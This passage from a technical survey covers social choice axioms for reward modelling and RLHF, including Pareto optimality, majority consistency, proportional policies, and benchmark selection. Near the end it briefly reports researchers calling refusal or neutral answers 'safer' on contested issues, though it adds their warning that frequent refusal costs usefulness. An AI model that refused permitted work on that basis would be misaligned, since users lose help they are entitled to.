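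Hollender and Kraiczy, in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show the cause with a single voter. Suppose the voter's weights are (0.5, 1) and the candidates are *a* at (1, 0), *b* at (0, 0) and *c* at (−0.1, 0.1). The voter gives them 0.5, 0 and 0.05 points, and so prefers *a* to *c* and *c* to *b*. If we fit a reward whose weight vector must have length one, the best fit is about (0.998, 0.055), which gives the candidates 0.998, 0 and −0.094 points. This reverses the voter's preference for *c* over *b*, which violates PO because there is only one voter.

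The table compares this fit with the voter's own weights, scaled to length one:

| Weights | Penalty for a over b | Penalty for a over c | Penalty for c over b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit: (0.998, 0.055) | 0.314 | 0.289 | 0.741 | 1.344 |
| Voter's own: (0.447, 0.894) | 0.494 | 0.512 | 0.671 | 1.677 |

The voter's own weights order every pair correctly but have a higher loss. Candidates b and c are so close together that ordering them correctly reduces the loss only slightly. Candidate a is far from both, and putting nearly all the weight on the first feature increases a's lead over each of them.

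Reversing two nearly identical candidates can matter, because a linear reward makes the same mistake with any two answers that differ in the same direction, however far apart they are. If somebody later writes an answer at (−1, 1), the voter would score it 0.5 points above b, while the reward model would score it 0.94 points below. Training a policy can also magnify small gaps. Idealized RLHF multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor proportional to e^(βr), where β sets how strongly the policy follows the reward. With β = 20, the gap of 0.094 makes b about 6.6 times more likely relative to c than before training.

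Without the limit on length, one voter would cause no problem. Multiplying the voter's own weights by 100 gives the candidates 50, 0 and 5 points, and the total loss falls to about 0.007.

With several voters, disagreement limits the length of the weight vector instead. If some voters prefer a to b and others prefer b to a, widening the reward gap in either direction eventually adds more loss than it removes. The large disputed differences then determine the vector's direction.

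Hollender and Kraiczy note that this can violate PO with only four candidates. Suppose a is at (2, 1), b at (1, 1), c at (0, 0) and c′ at (−0.001, 0.0005). Two thirds of the voters have weights (0.2, 1) and rank the candidates a, b, c′, c. The other third have weights (−1, 0) and rank them c′, c, b, a. The best fit gives a about 0.88 points, b 0.52, c 0 and c′ −0.0003, so it ranks c above c′ and reverses the only preference that all voters share. It also violates PMC, because it does not return the ranking that two thirds of the voters have.

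### A rule that satisfies both axioms

With free scores, fitting to majority labels satisfied both axioms. Ge and colleagues prove that with linear rewards it still satisfies PMC but can violate PO. Every rule that uses only the winner of each pairwise majority vote can also violate PO.

Their proof uses nine candidates and five voters. As in the seven-candidate example, one candidate beats every other in a majority vote, but no linear reward can rank it first, so the rule must rank some rival above it. For each possible rival, Ge and colleagues construct rankings for the five voters that produce the same majorities and in which all five prefer the majority winner to that rival. A rule that depends only on the majorities gives the same ranking in all these cases, so it violates PO in the case built for the rival it ranks above the majority winner.

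A rule that also knows which preferences are unanimous can satisfy both axioms. Ge and colleagues call theirs leximax Copeland subject to PO:

1. Count how many others each candidate beats in a majority vote. This is its Copeland score.
2. Take the candidates in order of their scores. For each one, check whether some linear reward could rank it first while respecting every unanimous preference. Put the first candidate that passes at the top.
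3. Fill the second place in the same way, with the first place fixed, and continue to the last place.

In the seven-candidate example, m has the highest Copeland score, 6, but no linear reward can rank it first. Candidate p1, with a score of 5, takes first place instead, because a linear reward with the first voter's weights ranks it first. Candidate m can then take second place. The remaining candidates follow in order of their scores, so the result is the first voter's ranking. It differs from the majority ranking only in the order of m and p1.

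The rule always finds a ranking because every voter's own ranking respects the unanimous preferences and comes from a linear reward. It also puts a candidate first whenever more than half of the voters do. However, the rule can give two groups of voters the same ranking when they vote separately but a different one when they vote together.

A larger difficulty is that the rule returns nothing if no linear reward respects every unanimous preference, which can happen when real annotators' preferences are not linear in the model's features. The rule also requires the majority's choice on every pair, although sampling can estimate this. Each check in the second and third steps solves a linear program, a standard optimization problem with linear constraints. A list of 2,000 answers could require about two million of these checks.

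### Larger reward models and better data

Rewards that are polynomials in the features are more flexible than linear rewards, but they can still violate PO and PMC. For every degree d, Hollender and Kraiczy construct an election with three voters and d(d + 1) + 2 candidates in which the best-fitting polynomial violates both axioms. Eight candidates are enough for degree two, and 112 for degree ten.

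In the construction, two voters care only about having more of the first feature, and one cares only about having more of the second. All three therefore prefer a candidate at (δ, δ) to one at (0, 0), where δ is a small positive number. The other candidates are arranged so that more of the first feature always comes with much less of the second. Because the majority wants more of the first feature, the formula −x₁ − x₂ gives exactly the scores with the lowest loss on these candidates. There are enough of them that no other polynomial of the same degree gives the same scores. The model therefore learns that less of both features is better, and it scores the candidate at (δ, δ) below the one at (0, 0), contrary to every voter's preference.

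Small neural networks can also violate PO. A ReLU network with one hidden layer sums functions that are each zero on one side of a line and rise or fall steadily on the other. For any fixed number of hidden units, starting at two, Hollender and Kraiczy construct an election in which the best-fitting network violates PO, provided its parameters stay within a certain range. They conjecture that the same holds for deeper networks and for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A larger network can satisfy PO in any one of these elections, but will violate it in some larger election. The theorems do not show how often such elections occur in real data.

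Developers can also change which answers they compare. For a linear voter, a comparison depends only on the difference between the two answers' features. The direction of that difference determines which answer the voter prefers, and its length affects how much the comparison counts in the loss. In the one-voter example, two long differences pointing in nearly the same direction outweighed a short one.

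Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear reward satisfies PO if the comparisons cover all directions evenly and have equal lengths. The loss must also be of a standard type, such as Bradley–Terry, and at least two voters must have weight vectors that point in different directions. By symmetry, each voter's total loss then depends only on the length of the fitted vector and its angle to that voter's vector. If the fitted vector reversed a unanimous preference, we could turn it towards the direction everyone prefers without changing its length. This would reduce its angle to every voter's vector and so lower every voter's loss, which means the original fit could not have been the best.

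This version of PO also covers pairs of answers not in the data. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) had already argued that the classical axioms need translating for RLHF, and unseen answers are one reason.

The result requires differences of equal length, because PO can fail when lengths vary, even if the differences cover all directions evenly. A developer can easily equalize the lengths by rescaling each difference before fitting. Covering all directions evenly is much harder when answers have hundreds of features. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest giving rare directions more weight or collecting more comparisons in those directions, but nobody has yet worked out how many comparisons would be enough.

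Even this ideal data set does not guarantee PMC. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that PMC should be guaranteed. With two types of voter, PMC makes the reward follow only the first type when that type has 50.1% of the votes, and only the second when the first has 49.9%. A developer might prefer a reward that moves gradually between the two.

### Adding slack to individual scores

In October 2026, Nasipuri and colleagues proposed keeping the linear reward but letting each candidate's score deviate from it by an amount called slack. In the example with a, b and c at 0, 1 and 2, no linear reward gives the ranking b, c, a. With a weight of 1 and a slack of 1.001 for b, the scores are 0, 2.001 and 2, which give that ranking.

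A linear program finds the weights that satisfy the axioms with the least total slack. It requires the preferred candidate to lead by at least a small margin in every unanimous pair and every majority pair. It also keeps each weight between −1 and 1, because otherwise it could avoid slack by scaling up the weights. If the majority preferences form a cycle, no scores can match all of them, so the program drops enough majority pairs to break every cycle but keeps every unanimous pair.

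Unlike leximax Copeland, this method returns a result for any set of rankings, and it solves one linear program instead of many. The total slack measures how far a linear reward is from satisfying the axioms at the chosen margin. But slack is defined only for candidates on the original list, so a deployed reward model has to score new answers with the linear part alone, which can violate the axioms.

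Minimizing slack can make the linear part worse. Nasipuri and colleagues give an example with a single voter and candidates at −3, −2, −1 and 60. At the minimum total slack of about 3.03, the linear part orders four of the six pairs incorrectly, whereas with a total slack of 4.95 it gets only two wrong. A second program therefore adds a penalty for pairs that the linear part orders incorrectly or by too small a margin.

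They tested both programs on data from the Habermas Machine, a system that writes statements for groups to deliberate on. In each election, five people ranked four statements. Each trial used 500 elections, with 2,000 statements in total and 768 features per statement. The table shows how often the linear part alone reversed the group's preference.

| Method | All pairs | Unanimous pairs | Other majority pairs | Time in seconds |
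|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% | 2,979 |
| Least slack | 1.59% | 0.65% | 1.91% | 309 |
| Slack with penalty | 1.39% | 0.44% | 1.72% | 722 |

The second program's share of reversed pairs was 16.12 percentage points lower than Bradley–Terry's. Some advantage is unsurprising, because the programs are designed to match majorities, while Bradley–Terry is fitted to the share of votes on each side. The test used the same statements that the methods were fitted to, so it shows that linear rewards with few violations exist for these data, but not that they would rank new statements correctly.

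### Why more features are not a complete answer

Adding features lets a reward model represent more rankings, but it can also reveal disagreements that no ranking can settle. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) prove that the difference between a reward model's loss and that of a perfect predictor of the pooled votes is exactly the sum of two parts. These are the embedding loss, which comes from answers that the features cannot tell apart, and the agreement cost, which comes from preferences that are visible in the features but that no set of scores can match.

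In their example, three answers have features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Two thirds of the votes favour the first answer over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. If the model uses only the first feature, it must give the first and third answers the same score, so it predicts a tie between them. If it uses both features, it can score all three separately, but the votes form a cycle. To match the vote shares, each answer would need a lead of ln 2, or about 0.69 points, over the next one in the cycle. The first answer would then have to score about 2.08 points higher than itself, which is impossible.

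Dong and colleagues conclude that a model can have too many features as well as too few. In experiments with joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgments of chatbot answers, the agreement cost rose with the number of features, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number.

The theory does not fully explain that result. A model with more features can reproduce the smaller model's scores without using the new features, so its lowest possible loss cannot be higher. In the three-answer example, the best fit gives all the answers equal scores with or without the second feature, so the total loss is the same and the second feature only moves it from embedding loss to agreement cost. The higher totals in the experiments probably come from the way the scores were fitted or restricted. More important for the axioms, extra features do not remove cycles, and PMC requires nothing of a reward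 model when the majorities form a cycle.

### Does it matter if unanimity is rare?

PO applies only when everyone agrees, which seldom happens in a large group. If each annotator independently had a 95% chance of preferring the better of two answers, 100 annotators would all prefer it only 0.6% of the time. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this, but they study PO because a rule that violates it ignores the strongest possible sign of agreement, which every standard voting rule respects.

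The fit can also fail when voters do not fully agree. If 1% of the voters in the four-candidate example switched to preferring c to c′, support for ranking c′ higher would only weaken, so the fit would still rank c above c′ and overrule the other 99%. Unanimity is common in small groups, though. The violation rates from the Habermas Machine imply that all five people agreed on about a quarter of the pairs, and the Bradley–Terry fit reversed one in 45 of these.

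Another reply from Hollender and Kraiczy is to treat written principles as the voters. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes constitutional AI, in which people write a list of principles and a language model uses them to judge which of two answers is better. The developer trains the reward model on these judgments. If the principles are helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, there are only three voters, and they will often agree. If each has the same 95% chance of favouring the better answer, all three would favour it about 86% of the time. A violation of PO would mean that a less helpful, less honest and more harmful answer gets the higher score.

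This makes PO much more relevant, but it assumes that each principle is close to a linear function of the features. Hollender and Kraiczy base this assumption on the hypothesis that language models represent some high-level concepts linearly. The approach also moves the question of representation to an earlier stage because, as Conitzer and colleagues point out, somebody still has to decide who contributes to the list and how to combine their views.

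### Why a minority still gets no share

A reward model could satisfy both PO and PMC and still follow the same majority's preference on every prompt. In the example where raters split 60 to 40 against emojis, PO has no effect on the choice because the raters never all agree, and PMC requires the answer without emojis to score higher every time. The same would hold for a 51 to 49 split.

Even a model that favoured emojis only in casual conversations would violate PMC on each of those prompts, because the majority prefers answers without emojis there too. Anyone who wants a reward model to divide decisions proportionally therefore has to give up PMC, at least on questions of taste.

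PO leaves more room for compromise, particularly in a policy, which can give probability to several answers. Conitzer and colleagues suggest doing so for controversial questions, because any single answer will leave out considerations that matter to one side. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* adapts PO to policies by requiring that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer is at least as probable. This still allows a 60 to 40 split when people disagree. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses linear social choice to study random dictatorship, in which one randomly chosen person's preferences determine the outcome.

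## Can a policy, or a small set of models, represent groups in proportion?

A reward model has to score one of two answers above the other, but a policy can give each of them some of the time. If 60% of people want answers without emojis and 40% want answers with them, a policy that uses emojis in 40% of its answers represents the two groups in proportion.

Ordinary RLHF reaches this split only by luck, because the result depends on the starting model and on β, which sets how strongly the policy follows the reward. Suppose the starting model uses emojis in half its answers. With β = 1, the Bradley–Terry lead of 0.41 points for answers without emojis lowers this share to 40%. With β = 10, the share falls to 1.7%, and a higher β pushes it closer to zero. If the starting model used emojis in 10% of its answers, β = 1 would leave the minority with about 7%.

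*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* shows that a policy that maximizes the reward, and so gives the minority nothing, is also unstable. When two answers have almost equal support, a few people changing their minds can switch the policy from always giving one answer to always giving the other.

### Following a randomly drawn person

The simplest proportional rule, random dictatorship, draws one person at random for each prompt and gives that person's favourite answer. A group that shares a favourite gets it with a probability equal to the group's share of the population. The rule satisfies PO, since an answer that everybody ranks below another is nobody's favourite. It also gives people no reason to lie, because a person's report matters only if the rule draws that person.

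Random dictatorship looks only at first choices. If 100 people have 100 different favourites but all share a second choice that suits everyone fairly well, the rule never gives that answer. It also ignores how much people care. Suppose 90 people would each gain one point of welfare if the policy gave answer a instead of answer b, while ten people would each lose ten points. Total welfare is ten points higher with answer b, but the rule gives answer a 90% of the time. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proves that the best possible total welfare can exceed the rule's by any factor.

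### One set of weights in place of a lottery

Running this lottery directly would take a separate model of each person. The same paper proves that a single model can have the same average effect on each person as the lottery, if people's preferences are linear in the model's features, as in linear social choice.

The result concerns a model that chooses between two answers. Let α be the difference between the two answers' features, and let θ be the model's weights. The model picks the first answer with probability σ(α · θ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t) is the Bradley–Terry formula. The model's impact is the average of

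α × (σ(α · θ) − 1/2)

over the prompts it will face. If we multiply each entry of the impact by a person's own weight for that feature and add up the results, we get that person's average gain compared with tossing a coin. Two models with the same impact are therefore equally good for everyone.

Each person has an ideal impact, which comes from always choosing the answer that person prefers. The impact of random dictatorship is the average of these ideal impacts. Any mixture of possible impacts is also possible, at least as a limit, and every impact in the interior of the possible range comes from some set of weights. A single model can therefore match the average exactly if it lies in the interior. If the average lies on the edge, for instance because everybody agrees, the model can get arbitrarily close to it with larger and larger weights.

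In the emoji example, the only feature is the number of emojis, and α is 1. The ideal impact is 1/2 for the 40% and −1/2 for the 60%, so the average is −0.1. The model has this impact when it chooses emojis with probability 0.4, which requires a weight of ln(0.4/0.6), or about −0.41.

The match holds on average but can fail on individual prompts. Suppose half the prompts offer a choice between no emojis and one, and the other half between none and two. Random dictatorship chooses emojis 40% of the time on both kinds of prompt. A model with a single emoji weight of about −0.244 uses the same number of emojis on average, but it chooses them 43.9% of the time on the first kind of prompt and 38.0% on the second.

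Ordinary reward fitting can produce the same impact without anyone intending it. This happens with a linear Bradley–Terry model if annotators always choose the answer they prefer, each annotator judges the same share of every kind of prompt, and the training prompts resemble those the model will face. The model must also choose answers at random according to the fitted probabilities, instead of always choosing the one with the highest score.

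The theorem assumes linearity, so if the features leave out something people care about, its guarantee covers only the part the features capture. The guarantee is also only approximate if training changes the features.

Proportional treatment can still leave people worse off than a coin toss would. In the emoji example, the minority gets its way 40% of the time instead of 50%. In a test with 2,387 people's judgments of chatbot answers, random dictatorship, RLHF and the policy with the highest total welfare each left some people worse off than random choices would have. A developer can instead maximize total welfare while guaranteeing each person a minimum, which lowers average welfare somewhat. If two groups want opposite things, a minimum at the coin-toss level forces an even split, whatever the groups' sizes.

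### What unlabelled comparisons reveal about group sizes

Random dictatorship requires knowing each person's favourite, but unlabelled comparisons show only the vote shares for each pair of answers. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proves that this is too little information, using two populations:

- In the first, a third of people rank the answers a, b, c, a third b, a, c, and a third c, a, b.
- In the second, two thirds rank them a, b, c, and one third c, b, a.

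In both populations, two thirds of people prefer a to b, two thirds prefer a to c, and two thirds prefer b to c. Random dictatorship would choose b a third of the time in the first population and never in the second. Because these shares are the same in both populations, no method that uses only them can match random dictatorship in both.

The shares do put a cap on the size of each group. Everyone whose favourite is b prefers b to each other answer, so this group cannot be larger than the smallest share that b wins in any comparison. The caps here are 2/3 for a, 1/3 for b and 1/3 for c. The paper's rule gives each answer a probability proportional to its cap u:

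π(i) = u(i) / (sum of all caps)

The caps add up to 4/3, so the policy divides each cap by 4/3. It then chooses alternative *a* half of the time, and *b* and *c* a quarter of the time each. In either population, every group gets at least three quarters of its share.

The paper calls this guarantee population-proportional alignment (PPA) with strength α. Every group is guaranteed to get at least a fraction α of its share. For this rule, α is at least one divided by the sum of the caps. With two answers, the caps are the true shares and α is 1. With more answers, any two caps add up to at most 1, so the caps of M answers add up to at most M/2, and every group gets at least 2/M of its share.

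No method can guarantee more for every population from comparison data alone. Even if every comparison splits evenly, one answer may be the favourite of half the population and the last choice of the other half, and the comparisons can't be used to tell which one. With 20 answers, the guarantee is therefore only a tenth of each group's share. Like random dictatorship's guarantee, it also covers only first choices.

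### Why maximal lotteries are not proportional

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) is another way to randomize. It trains a policy against copies of itself until no other policy produces answers that people prefer to its own more than half the time. For a single prompt with a finite list of answers and no penalty for diverging from the starting model, the result is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery.

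The survey by Halpern and colleagues explains that a maximal lottery mixes answers only when no single answer beats every other in a majority vote. If one does, the lottery always gives that answer, so the emoji fans never get the answer they prefer.

Even then, the probabilities need not be proportional to the groups' sizes. Suppose 45% of people rank the answers a, b, c, 35% rank them b, c, a, and 20% rank them c, a, b. Majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. The maximal lottery gives a with probability 60%, b with 10% and c with 30%, so c, the favourite of the 20% group, is three times as likely as b, the favourite of the 35% group.

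Maximal lotteries have a different advantage in how much people benefit on average. A policy's distortion is the highest achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit the policy provides, in the worst case that fits the comparisons. When annotators choose fairly reliably, a maximal lottery's distortion is at most about half the worst-case distortion of reward maximization. No method does better if each annotator makes one comparison.

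The rules also differ in how much a group can gain by lying. In an example from *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, 30% of people rank the answers a, b, c, 45% rank them b, a, c, and 25% rank them c, a, b. The 45% group then pretends to rank them b, c, a. The table gives the probabilities of a, b and c before and after this change.

| Rule | Honest reports | After the lie |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 30%, 45%, 25% | 30%, 45%, 25% |
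| Reward maximization | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 100%, 0% |
| Maximal lottery | 100%, 0%, 0% | 50%, 40%, 10% |
| Probabilities proportional to caps | 44%, 36%, 20% | 30%, 45%, 25% |

Under reward maximization, lying raises the share of the time that the group gets its favourite from 0% to 100%. The same lie under the cap rule raises it from 36% to 45%, the group's true share of the population. The paper's second new axiom, population-bounded manipulability, requires a limit on such gains that depends on the group's size. Under the cap rule, a group with a share w of the population can never get its favourite more than (1 + w)/2 of the time, which is 72.5% for this group.

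### The price of proportionality

No rule can satisfy PPA and always choose the majority winner, because with a 60 to 40 split, doing so leaves the smaller group with none of its share. The paper therefore adds a parameter, also called β, which makes each answer's probability proportional to u × e^(βu). At β = 0, this is the cap rule. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the answer with the highest cap, which is the majority winner whenever there is one. With honest reports in the example above, β = 10 raises the probability of a from 44% to about 76% and lowers that of c from 20% to about 2%.

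The researchers tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The film that RLHF recommended won 78% of comparisons with a randomly chosen film, and the NLHF policy won 77%, but each gave at least one group nothing. The cap rule won 60%, but every group got at least 49% of its share. A group that misreported its preferences gained an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 under NLHF and less than 0.1 under the new rule with β = 1.

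They also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and compared the cap rule with direct preference optimization (DPO), a version of RLHF that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Win rates are measured against the model before training. "Share received" is the fraction of its share that the worst-served group got.

| Test | Cap rule: win rate | Cap rule: share received | DPO: win rate | DPO: share received |
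|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite colour, ten options | 62% | 9% | 86% | 0% |
| Answers for pupils or PhD students | 76% | 14% | 77% | 13% |
| Friendly or unfriendly answers | 84% | 50% | 85% | 38% |

The trained models fall far short of the theorem's guarantee. With exact shares, the rule guarantees every group at least 20% of its share when there are ten colours, and all of it when there are two groups. In the second test, the trained model barely differed from DPO. The researchers partly blame noise from GPT-4.1, which sorted the generated answers into groups for the last two tests. But the trained model also missed the guarantee in the colour test, which did not use this step, so some of the shortfall must come from training or from the limited sample of comparisons.

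### Compressing many rankings into a few

A policy that mixes viewpoints shows each user one answer at a time. A developer could instead train a few models with different viewpoints, then let users choose between them or show several answers together. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* studies which viewpoints such a set should contain. It takes n rankings of the same candidates and returns k rankings, so a quota is n/k voters. The paper defines three axioms, each for any whole number t:

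- Positional proportionality: if t quotas of voters place a candidate in their top ℓ ranks, at least t output rankings do too.
- Pairwise proportionality: if t quotas of voters rank c above c′, at least t output rankings do too.
- Proportionality for solid coalitions (PSC): if t quotas of voters rank the same set of candidates above all others, in any order, at least t output rankings do too.

None of the axioms implies another. Suppose four voters have the rankings abc, abc, bca and cab, and we want two output rankings, so the quota is two voters.

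| Output | Positional | Pairwise | PSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| acb, cba | yes | no | no |
| bac, cab | no | yes | no |
| abc, bac | no | no | yes |
| abc, bca | yes | yes | yes |

The first output puts *c* above *b* twice, although three of the four voters prefer *b*. The second never puts *a* first, although half the voters do. The third always puts *c* last, although half the voters rank it first or second.

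Positional proportionality is always achievable. The proof fills a table with one column for each of the k output rankings and one row for each rank. Going down the rows, it adds just enough copies of each candidate to meet the axiom's requirement for the ranks so far. The requirements for the top ℓ ranks never add up to more than the ℓ × k cells in the first ℓ rows, so every entry appears early enough. Hall's marriage theorem, a result about matching, then implies that each row can be rearranged so that every column contains each candidate once.

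PSC is always achievable too. The proof treats each ranking as a path that starts with no candidates and adds one at a time. It sends k/n units of flow along each voter's path, so any set of candidates that t quotas of voters rank on top receives at least t units. A standard network-flow theorem guarantees that k whole paths can replace this fractional flow and still meet these minimums. These paths are the output rankings. Both methods run in polynomial time.

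Pairwise proportionality can be impossible for any number of outputs k ≥ 2 when there are at least k + 2 voters. The paper's example for four voters and two outputs has 24 candidates in four groups of six. Both outputs must follow any preference that all four voters share, and if the voters split evenly on a pair, each side needs one output. Within each group, some of these requirements form a cycle that no single ranking can fully satisfy, so the two outputs must divide the evenly split pairs between them. But the groups are linked so that any ranking that respects all the unanimous preferences satisfies none of the split requirements in at least one cycle, which leaves the other output to satisfy that whole cycle alone.

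Such examples may be rare. For four voters and two outputs, an exhaustive search found a solution for every election with up to seven candidates. Some restrictions on preferences also rule them out. Preferences are single-peaked if the candidates can be placed on a line so that each voter likes them less the further they are from the voter's favourite in either direction. All three axioms can then be satisfied together. Preferences are single-crossing if the voters can be placed in an order so that, for any two candidates, all the voters who prefer one come before all those who prefer the other. Pairwise proportionality and PSC can then be satisfied together, even if the outputs must be voters' own rankings.

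In general, choosing the outputs from the voters' own rankings can make every one of the axioms impossible. The paper's example has four voters and six candidates, and we want two outputs:

| Voter | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b | c, d | e, f |
| 2 | a, b | d, c | f, e |
| 3 | b, a | c, d | f, e |
| 4 | b, a | d, c | e, f |

Any two voters agree on the order of exactly one pair, and the other two voters order that pair the opposite way. If we choose voters 1 and 2, both outputs put a first, although half the voters put b first. This violates all three axioms, and every other choice of two voters fails in the same way on some pair. Combining voter 1's ranking with the new ranking b, a, d, c, f, e solves the problem, because each pair then appears once in each order. A developer therefore cannot always represent a population by picking a few typical annotators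 and training a model on each.

The theorems assume complete rankings of a fixed list. The paper leaves open how to keep the guarantees when people provide only partial rankings, or when each output must be a ranking that some trainable reward function can produce.

### Matching the vote shares on average

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, relax pairwise proportionality and make it usable with ordinary RLHF data. They fit several reward functions with weights that add up to 1. For each pair of answers, they compare the total weight of the reward functions that score the first answer higher with the share of people who prefer it. The set is ε-pairwise calibrated if the squared difference between these two numbers, averaged over prompts and pairs of answers, is at most ε.

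Averaging makes the condition much easier to meet. If we draw k people at random and give each a reward function, the expected squared error on a pair with vote share p is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). So some set of 25 reward functions has an average squared error of at most 0.01, a typical gap of ten percentage points, however large the population is. Finding a set with no error is NP-hard, even for one prompt with known vote shares.

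But the average error can be small even if one group loses every time it disagrees with the rest. Suppose 10% of people disagree with everyone else on 5% of the comparisons. Ignoring them completely adds only 0.1² × 0.05 = 0.0005 to the error.

Perfect calibration doesn't guarantee proportional first choices either. In the population where a, b and c are each the favourite of a third of the people, two reward functions can match every vote share. One ranks the answers a, b, c and has weight 2/3, and the other ranks them c, b, a and has weight 1/3. A system that picked one of these functions at random and gave its top answer would never give b. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons between two answers cannot reveal such preferences over larger sets.

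They also propose removing outliers, which are reward functions that disagree with the population far more often than the best single reward does. If the set is well calibrated, such rewards have little total weight, so removing them raises the error only slightly. This can exclude extreme views, but it can also exclude a minority. If 90% of people always disagree with the other 10%, the majority's reward disagrees with a randomly drawn person 10% of the time and the minority's 90% of the time. A filter that allows eight times the lowest possible disagreement would remove the minority's reward, and the error would rise only from 0 to 0.01.

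The training method adds one reward model at a time and recalculates the weights after each addition. The first model fits the vote shares, and each later one fits the remaining error. On four datasets, sets of two to four models were better calibrated on new prompts than any single reward function could be. For example, on a pair that splits 60 to 40, a single reward function has a squared error of at least 0.4² = 0.16. Using more than about six models made little difference. The reward models ranked 100 answers to the same prompt in clearly different ways, but the researchers did not train a separate policy for each reward.

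### Representative benchmarks

Model evaluation raises a similar problem. Running hundreds of benchmarks is expensive, so organizations publish smaller sets. In *Metritocracy*, Procaccia, Schiffer and colleagues (2025) treat each benchmark as a voter that ranks language models and ask which benchmarks to keep.

Their first condition sets a group size g. If a model is among the top r on ℓ × g benchmarks, it must be among the top r on at least ℓ of the benchmarks kept. This is positional proportionality, except that the outputs must be chosen from the inputs, so keeping n/g benchmarks may not be enough. If the four voters in the table above were benchmarks, a group size of two would require keeping three of them. A greedy method always meets the condition with at most about (n/g) × ln m benchmarks, where m is the number of models.

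The first condition keeps a model's high placings from disappearing but allows them to become too frequent. A second condition requires the share of benchmarks on which a model ranks in the top r to change by at most ε in either direction. Average Borda scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, then also change by at most ε. In general, ln(2m)/ε² benchmarks are enough for m models, or about 550 for 120 models and an ε of 0.1.

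Real collections need far fewer. Procaccia and colleagues tested their methods on 141 tasks from BIG-bench, 34 from HELM and 50 measures of hospital safety. The shorter versions in use contain 24, 7 and 12 of these, respectively. HELM's short version also includes some other tests, which they left out of the comparison. In each case, they found a smaller selection that did better on the first condition, and another that did better on the second.

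Benchmarks have no right to be represented, so the guarantee is only as useful as the full collection. If most of the benchmarks test mathematics, so will most of a representative selection. A selection that represents the rankings of today's models may not represent those of later models, so the researchers recommend recalculating it from time to time.

### Should minorities get a share of factual answers?

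Proportionality makes sense for preferences, such as how often to use emojis, but not for arithmetic. If 10% of annotators believe that 7 × 8 is 54, random dictatorship gives that wrong answer 10% of the time.

According to the survey by Halpern and colleagues, standard RLHF treats conflicting judgments as noisy observations of one truth, when they may show that people hold different values. The two explanations call for opposite rules. Suppose that 11 annotators each have a 70% chance of recognizing the correct answer, independently of one another. The majority is then right about 92% of the time, while a randomly drawn annotator is right only 70% of the time, so a majority vote removes most of the errors that a proportional rule would keep. But if a 70 to 30 split reflects taste, a majority vote removes a legitimate preference.

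Vote shares can look the same whether or not a prompt has a correct answer. Asking the same people again would expose careless mistakes, but not a false belief that a group holds consistently. Someone therefore has to decide which prompts have a correct answer before applying any proportional rule, including under Peters's proposal to treat prompts as rounds.

In their work on reward ensembles, Halpern and colleagues write that a single standard may suit goals such as safety, while several reward functions suit tasks where people's backgrounds and beliefs lead them to different answers. They suggest showing several answers for policy questions, letting the user's stated preferences select a model for a personal assistant, and picking a model at random for creative work. For highly contested issues, they consider a neutral answer or a refusal often safer than mirroring the population, but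 they warn that neutral wording can hide a bias and that a system that refuses too often is less useful.

Many questions involve both facts and values. Whether a city should ban cars from its centre, for example, depends on how much cleaner the air would be and on how people weigh clean air against convenience. A developer could first discard answers that contain false claims and then apply a proportional rule to the rest. The theorems would still hold for the remaining answers, and each group would get its share for its favourite among them. An answer could also report that some people hold a mistaken belief without endorsing that belief. However, whoever checks the facts could classify a minority's values as errors, and the guarantees would not reveal this because they cover only the remaining answers.

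## Can a learned voting rule be trained or checked to satisfy an axiom?

A neural network can be a voting rule that takes a profile as input and outputs a winner or committee. Researchers have tried to make such networks satisfy axioms by changing their training.

### Turning an axiom into a training signal

Training changes a network's parameters in small steps that reduce a loss. A count of axiom violations makes a poor loss because a small step usually leaves the winner unchanged, so the count stays the same and doesn't show which direction is better.

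Hornischer and Terzopoulou (2024), in *Learning How to Vote with Principles*, use smooth penalties instead. Their networks give each candidate in a single-winner election a probability of winning. For Pareto optimality (PO), the penalty is the sum of the probabilities of all candidates whom every voter ranks below the same other candidate. For anonymity, which requires the same result when voters swap ballots, the penalty is how much the output changes after such swaps. A network could avoid the PO penalty by electing nobody, so they penalize that too.

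In *What Voting Rules Actually Do*, Caiata, Armstrong and Larson (2025) use axioms to choose training labels. For each training profile, they search all possible committees for the one that violates the fewest axioms, and they train a network to reproduce it. With seven candidates there are at most 35 committees to search, but with 100 candidates and 20 seats there would be about 5 × 10²⁰.

### How often trained networks violate axioms

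Caiata and colleagues used elections with 50 voters and five to seven candidates. Voters ranked the candidates and approved their top k, where k was the number of seats. The rankings came from 16 artificial distributions and a mixture of all 16. The distributions ranged from one in which all voters had the same ranking to one in which rankings were completely random. For each setting, the researchers trained the networks on 25,000 profiles and tested them on another 25,000 from the same distribution.

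The table shows average violation rates for seven candidates. Dummett's condition applies proportionality for solid coalitions to ℓ quotas of voters who share their top ℓ candidates. If there is a committee whose members all beat every outsider in a majority vote, the Condorcet axiom requires the rule to elect it. An entry of 0 means no violations, and 0.0% means a rate below 0.05%.

| Rule | All 13 axioms | JR | EJR | Core | Dummett | Condorcet |
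|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 6.1% | 1.5% |
| Borda count | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 12.5% |
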